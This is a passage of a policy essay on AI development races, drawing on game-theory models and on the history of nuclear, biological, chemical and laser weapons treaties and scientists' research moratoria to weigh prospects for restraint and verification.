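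Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when the teams do not know how they rank. When everybody knows the ranking, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. This seems to weaken the case that openness will calm a race, but the teams in the model choose only once and cannot react to each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a rate g, more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the outcome depends on two cutoffs for the rate of disaster, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:

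- Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. They don't even want a joint slowdown, because racing together earns each of them more than keeping pace with safety research.
- Between the cutoffs, the firms may settle into racing or into keeping pace with safety research, much as in a stag hunt.
- Above the upper cutoff, racing flat out is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

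With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes restraint easier. These firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so firms that also cared about the people it would kill should slow down at lower levels of risk.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so in part of the middle range restraint survives only if the rival finds out quickly. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. A team that learns a rival is close behind may be tempted to cut corners, but if firms can discover that a rival has broken its word, they can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating.

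All this theory assumes that people respond sensibly to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers race each other. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted more caution at higher risk, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

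Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so somebody needs to repeat the experiment. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, and only if that player won or tied, so nobody faced a shared disaster. Still, we would expect players in a stag hunt to copy their opponents, and these players' indifference to the size of the risk suggests that we shouldn't rely on danger alone to slow a race.

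### Rivals who were not racing

The right choice in a stag hunt depends on what the rival will do, so past judgements of rivals are useful evidence, and some of the most important ones were badly wrong.

The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it expected Germany to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay based mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, dates Germany's decision against an all-out effort to June 1942. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that the reaction would set fire to the atmosphere. The United States did most of its work after Germany had dropped out. The first American chain reaction came six months after the German decision, in December 1942, and spending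 on the Manhattan Project eventually reached 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

In 1942 the Americans did not know whether Germany would build an atomic bomb, and it is hard to blame them for going on. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been close to the worst outcome imaginable, and when a rival's victory would be that bad, rushing can be the better choice even if the rival will probably hold back. It is harder to explain the work after late 1944 as a race, because by then it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat therefore asked to leave the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. By then the war with Japan had given the American government another reason to want the bomb.

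The missile gap was a more complete illusion. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, and that November the Gaither Report, a secret American study, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and he worked seventy-hour weeks on how to survive the attack he expected. In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate counted four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones.

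The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials made it worse by sidelining dissenting views from the Army and Navy and keeping information about the real Soviet forces secret for years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). According to *Are you really in a race?*, the scare may have brought large-scale American missile deployment forward by about five years. That figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but the scare does seem to have sped up deployment, because a crash programme would have been harder to justify against four missiles.

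The same thing had already happened with aircraft. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers, which could not reach the continental United States because of design flaws.

### Rivals who were

The essay uses these cases to illustrate a warning, so they cannot show how often governments imagine races that do not exist. It also gives an example of the opposite mistake, underestimating a real rival. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Anyone who had opposed further American work in 1946 because they believed the Soviet Union was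 a decade from a bomb would have misjudged how close it was.

Biological weapons are a more troubling counterexample, because one side did hold back. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and his administration destroyed them. The Soviet leadership did not believe in this restraint. It thought the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States could safely be wrong about its rival because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, but the same mistake would have endangered a country that had given up its only defence.

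Good information about a rival is valuable because mistakes happen in both directions. Suppose you think your rival is equally likely to hold back or to rush. Using the scores in the first table, you can expect 0.4375 if you hold back and 0.425 if you rush, so the choice hardly matters. If you could first find out what your rival will do and then match it, you could expect 0.5125. Better intelligence would have favoured restraint in 1957 and urgency in 1946.

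### A rival who sees no danger

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides fear the outcome. Carlsmith points out that an actor who thinks the danger is imaginary is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Such an actor will rush whatever the other side does, which rules out a stag hunt. It also sees no benefit in everyone slowing down, which rules out a prisoner's dilemma, where each player would welcome an agreement that bound them both.

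The scores show that the change is gradual. The table below gives the rival's view of its prospects, with the original values for each kind of world order. In the second row, the rival believes the risk of extinction is 30% if it builds first and 40% if you do. In the last row, it sees no risk in any outcome.

| Risk the rival sees in building first | Both hold back | Rival alone rushes | Both rush | You alone rush |
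|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.675 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A rival that puts the risk at 50% will hold back if it trusts you to do the same. A rival that puts it at 30% will rush unless an agreement with verification and penalties stops it, but it would still like such an agreement. A rival that sees no danger gains nothing from a mutual halt, and if delay hurt it at all, it would prefer that everyone rushed. It needs evidence that the danger is real, and if evidence does not persuade it, only payment or pressure can make it stop. So two governments that agree about the value of winning may still fail to agree on a slowdown because they judge the danger differently.

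One such actor can unsettle the others, because nobody can be sure who it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study reasonable firms, which would stop if their rival did, but suspect that the rival may never stop. In one example, racing is so dangerous that stopping is worth a considerable gamble. If firms take an average of two units of time to notice that a rival has stopped, two reasonable firms will race until disaster strikes when each puts the chance that the other is reasonable below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Above 17%, racing until disaster becomes less likely as that chance rises.

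Faster detection does not always help these firms. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will notice sooner and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until the other has visibly stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, speeding up detection first destroys an arrangement in which both firms stop together, and only much faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again.

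A cautious side facing a rival committed to racing may do better to work on safety than to race. Grace built a rough model in which the rival puts all its effort into speed, and any safety research you do is half as useful to the rival as it is to you. With the numbers she chose, including only a 7% chance that an unsafe machine would cause doom, your best choice was to put everything into safety, even though this removed your chance of winning. A safer victory for the rival was worth more to you than an equal chance of an unsafe victory of your own. She doubts that the model is very good, and the answer changes with the assumptions. It also depends on the rival using the research, which someone who denies the danger has little reason to do unless the safer methods also make the product work better.

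## Bans on weapons and how states kept or broke them

A government that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon may gain power over every government that gave it up. States therefore have a stronger reason to cheat on weapons bans than on bans on refrigerants or cloning. Some weapons bans forbid states to develop or own a weapon, and others forbid only its use.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and store them. During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it in battle against one another, largely because each expected the other side to retaliate in kind. Iraq had joined the protocol, but in the 1980s it gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, who had little or no means of retaliating in kind. Most later treaties tried to get rid of the weapons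 themselves.

| Treaty | Development or manufacture | Possession | Use | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Allowed | Allowed | Banned in war | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Banned, except for five states | Banned, except for five states | Not mentioned | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Banned | Banned | Banned by implication | None |
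| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | None |

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that no country should have them. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the committee's other advisers thought inspections alone could not enforce such a ban. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the committee instead proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. States would keep only the safer civilian plants. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement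 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American version that June, told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version returned mining and refining to private companies and added severe penalties. The committee had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no state could veto.

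Under the American plan, compliance checks would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies. He said the United States was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months. It also left each country to punish its own violators and kept the veto.

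In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post, haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947, more than 100 in 1949, and more than 10,000 by 1959.

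Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the army had shrunk too far to defend Europe without it, and they expected the American monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

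Inspection was also a problem that goodwill might not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given one side enough information without seeming to threaten the other's existence. But neither government wanted an agreement enough to test this, so the plan's failure is better evidence about the politics of 1946 than about what inspectors can do.

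### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to make or acquire them, and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

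IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons stays in civilian use. For the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq took advantage of this by running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

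Matthijs Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Bleek's (2017) dataset, described in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. (A summary from the paper's other publisher gives 16 launches.) By this count, 21 of the 31 stopped short of a bomb, so Maas is right that most efforts were abandoned. But 14 of those 21 countries never launched a programme, and ten of the 17 that did (59%) got the bomb.

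Most nuclear restraint happened early, before a government had built the laboratories and hired the staff. A country that launched a programme was more likely than not to succeed. Not every country counted as having stopped chose to, since Iraq's programme ended in military defeat. South Africa is the only clear case of a state that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It dismantled six around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

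Lack of ability explains only part of this record. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed the technical capacity to build nuclear bombs, but only ten built them. (The two groups of 31 overlap but are not the same.) According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, civilian nuclear programmes seldom led to weapons largely because worried governments intervened to prevent it. Fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb may therefore have helped to limit its spread, whereas fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one.

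Some of those interventions relied on military protection. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan, both dependent on the United States for defence, were working towards a bomb, partly because they doubted that American protection would last. The United States threatened to reduce its support, and both backed down. Taiwan later resumed some of the work, and the United States made it stop again in 1988. A security guarantee makes a bomb less necessary and gives the protector something to withhold. The United States had no such leverage over North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy pressure.

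Security guarantees can't be the whole explanation. Sweden, neutral and without a formal protector, dropped its plans for nuclear weapons in the 1960s as the cost rose and its military leaders came to prefer conventional forces. Sandberg judges that political pressure did more than law to hold back the spread of these weapons. The two are hard to separate, because the treaty gave governments agreed rules to enforce and inspectors could report violations.

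### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains states without the bomb much more than states with it. Separate treaties limited the American and Russian arsenals, which together hold about 86% of the world's warheads. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) describes the last of them, New START, signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each carry out up to 18 inspections of the other's sites a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, so each side had to rely mostly on its own intelligence. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

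In May 2026, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a statement at their third review conference in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of their own disarmament.

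The conflict over Iran may do the treaty more lasting damage than the missing statement. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) lists both Iran's breach of its inspection obligations and the American and Israeli strikes on Iran among the strains on the treaty. Supporters of the strikes can argue that violators should expect punishment. Other governments may conclude that letting inspectors in did not protect Iran, and that a finished bomb would have. If enough of them do, the Soviet worry of 1946 that inspection prepares the way for attack will become more common.

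Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and they announced no talks on limiting weapons. China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries, though it is growing quickly.

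### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose. Its members agreed in 1996 that it also bans their use as weapons, which its main prohibition does not mention. The exception for peaceful purposes is unavoidable because a laboratory needs anthrax to develop a vaccine against it.

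The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused may hold a veto there, as the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the Biological Weapons Convention, together with the United States and Britain. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business, to extend the biological weapons work its army was already doing. The combined programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after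 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed for some twenty years to stop one of its own sponsors, the Soviet Union, from developing and holding biological weapons, although the Soviet Union is not known to have used them in war. The lack of inspectors made cheating much easier, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons. It wanted them partly because it distrusted Nixon's renunciation of them. Rival governments may also disagree about a weapon's military value, as these two did. American officials considered biological weapons slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, while Soviet leaders thought them worth an enormous investment, even though they already had nuclear weapons.

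During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections, which would have required declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing American defence research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Still, visits to Biopreparat's largest plants would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to pass them off as civilian, because vaccine production has little use for bomb-filling equipment.

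Sandberg thinks that the taboo against biological weapons and broad political agreement have slowed their spread, at least for now. He may be right, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so there is little evidence of whether states comply. For most of the 1980s, many people would have thought the Soviet Union was complying, though it was secretly violating the treaty.

### Chemical weapons

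The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. Inspectors from the convention's own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watch the destruction and visit commercial chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

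Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 and destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. It finished eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, mostly because burning or neutralising nerve agent safely near American towns was slow and expensive. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons of a whole class under inspection.

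Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's biggest failure. It had not joined when, in August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes and urged by Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. Ships had removed everything it declared by June 2014, but in April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

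OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to let the organisation name attackers itself. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma. Assad's government denied carrying out any of them. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites might have had some connection with chemical weapons, far more than Assad had declared.

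The inspectors were good at confirming that a government had destroyed the weapons it declared, but much worse at finding any it had hidden. Even so, the partial success in Syria probably saved lives, because Assad could no longer use 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Water companies everywhere use chlorine, so nobody can ban its possession, and the attack on Douma was a violation only because using chlorine as a weapon is banned.

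Military value helps explain who kept the convention. Well-trained soldiers with masks and suits can fight on through gas, and both Russia and the United States had more effective weapons, so they gave up little by destroying their chemical weapons. Gas is far more useful to a government that wants to drive civilians out of a besieged town. Chemical weapons are also useful to assassins. In March 2018, six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile was gone, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Such an attack takes only a few grams, and no inspectorate could account for amounts that small.

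### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, engineers could build a portable laser that would permanently blind a distant soldier. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs, and the American army was close to buying its own. That October, governments adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in July 1998. States may still develop and keep such lasers, and the protocol provides for no inspections.

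The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month that governments adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers, and no army is known to have made them a regular weapon since. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, celebrated it as the first since 1868 to stop a weapon of military interest before it had any victims on the battlefield. Sandberg reports that the protocol has wide support and that there seems to be little interest in the weapons, but he notes that armies have developed lasers to dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get round the ban.

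The usual objection to citing the ban on blinding laser weapons as an example of restraint is that armies gave up something they hardly needed. A rifle is cheaper than a laser and works better in smoke or fog. The protocol still allows the lasers that armies value, which measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy optics, and it does not prohibit blindness that they cause incidentally.

That objection is strong but incomplete. Two large armed forces had paid for blinding lasers, so someone in them wanted the weapons and thought they would work. Doctors and the Red Cross based their campaign on the horror of mass blinding. Lasers therefore meet the test for deliberate restraint better than electric cars or giant bombs do. They are evidence that stigma can decide a close case, when a weapon offers a small advantage and officials would rather avoid the embarrassment of using it.

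### Verification, value and pressure

A simple calculation shows how verification and military value interact. Let B be what a state gains from a secret weapon if nobody finds out, C what it loses if somebody does, and p the chance of discovery. Cheating pays when (1 − p)B is greater than pC, so inspectors can deter it only if p is at least

B/(B + C).

To deter a government that weighs the expected gain from cheating against the expected penalty, inspectors must catch half of all cheats if the gain equals the penalty. If the gain is only a tenth of the penalty, a 9% chance of discovery is enough, and newspapers and defectors might provide that without inspectors. If the gain is nine times the penalty, even an 80% chance of discovery will not deter such a government.

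Blinding lasers fit the second case. The benefit of breaking the ban (B) was so small that the ban did not need verification. Nuclear weapons are closer to the third case, which is why pressure mattered so much. Inspections raised the chance of being caught (p). Threats to withdraw protection from South Korea and Taiwan raised the penalty (C), and the protection itself lowered the benefit of building a bomb. North Korea's leaders believed that the bomb would keep them in power, so they probably judged its benefit to be greater than any penalty short of war.

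The closest thing to a test of verification is a comparison of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, because Moscow was party to both. It expanded its biological arsenal under the first, which had no inspectors, and destroyed 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the second, which did. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without inspections, because the Cold War ended between the two treaties. By 1997 Russia was short of money and wanted good relations with the West, which helped to pay for the destruction.

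Another reason not to credit verification with everything is that states agree most readily to thorough inspections when they don't much want the weapon. The treaties with the best inspections therefore tend to be those that governments would have kept anyway. In 1946, when the bomb was the most valuable weapon in the world, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on any inspections. A ban on a weapon of little value can hold with little checking, as with blinding lasers. Inspections can help too, but alone they have seldom held back a government that was convinced it needed the weapon.

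The activity a treaty bans also matters. A ban on using a weapon is easier to police than a ban on laboratory work, because use creates victims and witnesses. Journalists and doctors reported the attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun within hours, whereas Biopreparat stayed hidden for more than fifteen years. But a ban on use can be enforced only after someone has broken it. That may be tolerable for a weapon that blinds or gasses people in one town, but it would not protect against a technology whose first serious accident could be too destructive to recover from.

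### Nuclear precedents for AI

Researchers who want to restrain AI turn to nuclear history more than to any of the other cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. They cover early attempts to control the atom, military strategy, international institutions and the safety of power plants. Many discuss an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, and most of those also stress the model's limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. The IAEA itself has struggled to enforce its rules, and private companies rather than governments lead the development of AI. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade everyone of the danger.

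Some of the reviewed authors are more hopeful about parts of the comparison. Several propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control bomb material, because chips are physical objects made by a concentrated industry. Hatz reports that they also note two problems. Chips give off no detectable radiation, and once a trained AI model has leaked, controlling the hardware that made it may no longer help. The second problem has no close parallel for nuclear material, which cannot be sent over the internet.

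Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which affects B in the calculation above. Once a country can reliably strike back after any nuclear attack, it gains little from further warheads, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. On one account in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and had found a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Rivals in AI may never reach a comparable point, and each might always expect to gain from one more step. But if they came to believe that the next step could kill everyone, its expected value would fall, and an agreement would need less verification.

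Hatz's main conclusion is that nuclear history can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ. People can take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn which approaches failed, and use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss. On this view, learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy hard to fault, because both a good match and a bad one would count in its favour. Her selection also favours the analogy, because she looked for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI and left out those that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. People who had decided that nuclear history was irrelevant had little reason to write such a paper. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but much weaker evidence that their recommendations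 would work.

The attempt at international control happened only once, and a single shock might have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore put less weight on the plan's failure than on how people behaved along the way. Only ten months after Hiroshima, the one country with the bomb formally offered to hand it over to an international body, on terms that heavily favoured itself. Few people would have thought even that possible a year earlier. Less encouragingly, Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that much of the American support came from officials who would accept control only if their country gave up almost nothing, and who abandoned the idea when the Soviet Union refused those terms.

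## Moratoria that scientists placed on their own research

Scientists have sometimes halted a line of research within months by asking their colleagues to stop, without a treaty or a new law. A weapons treaty, by comparison, takes years to negotiate and binds only the governments that join it.

Scientists can hold back their own field because a researcher needs other people's consent. A funder has to pay for the experiment, a safety or ethics board has to approve it, somebody has to provide a site, and a journal has to publish the results if the researcher wants credit for them. If each of the four independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the experiment would get through only about 6% of the time. When a field is new, few laboratories can do the work, and the people who run them review one another's grants and sit on the same committees. A reputation for recklessness can end a career.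 Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that scientific communities have the most influence early in a technology's development. They are also small enough for one prestigious scientist to change what the others consider acceptable.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

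By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a way to copy foreign genes in bacteria that was simple enough for many laboratories to learn. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

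About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the NIH made such rules a condition of its grants, with four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory practice, and the highest required the kind of facility used to study the deadliest germs.

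Scientists then used contained experiments to test whether the rules were necessary. In one set, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice became infected far less easily from these bacteria than from the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria.

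The moratorium worked as a temporary restraint, because the weakened bacteria and the containment rules were in place before the riskier experiments began. It is much weaker evidence about whether scientists would give up a technology permanently. The full halt lasted seven months, covered only some experiments, and came from people who wanted to do the work. The danger also turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether biologists would have given up a promising technique if the mice had fallen ill.

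Critics complain that the scientists kept the agenda narrow. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and the discussion was almost entirely about laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued that biologists had turned the problem into one they could solve themselves by treating it as a matter of containment. The narrower agenda made it possible to agree in four days. But leaving out weapons looks bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to make germs more resistant to antibiotics.

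Non-scientists could have handled a wider discussion. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local residents studied them. The board listened to scientists on both sides and let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions.

### The reluctance to test solar geoengineering

Berg and his colleagues resumed work once they had rules. Climate scientists held back much longer from solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space. The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles high in the atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this in 1991 and lowered the average global temperature by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

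According to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by the research group AI Impacts, there was once a taboo against publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Many climate scientists worried that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published a paper that took the idea seriously. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year, an effect that someone with less standing might not have had.

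The reluctance to experiment outdoors lasted longer. Harvard's SCoPEx project, led by Frank Keutsch, planned to release a small amount of calcium carbonate or another material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, was meant only to test the equipment. Environmental groups and Indigenous people objected to the technology's possible risks and complained that the researchers had not consulted local communities. The project's independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until it had heard from the Swedish public, and the Keutsch Group said it fully supported the recommendation.

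The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of a test to the opposition, while Keutsch said it was time to pursue other research in the field. Several members of the advisory committee concluded that even small outdoor experiments need governance. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) argues that setting standard rules in advance can reduce this kind of conflict.

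### How much value people gave up

AI Impacts treats geoengineering as a case in which people resisted an enormous temptation. It estimates that spraying would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent most of the damage from climate change, a benefit of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, might cost up to about $100 billion a year more. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the world would gain a net $890 billion a year.

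That estimate assumes that the particles would prevent most of the damage while causing little harm of their own, which critics doubt. Reflecting sunlight would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, and it might shift rainfall. If a government suddenly stopped spraying after decades, the warming that the particles had offset would return within a few years. Most of the benefits are also in the future, so people have given up little of the mid-century figure so far.

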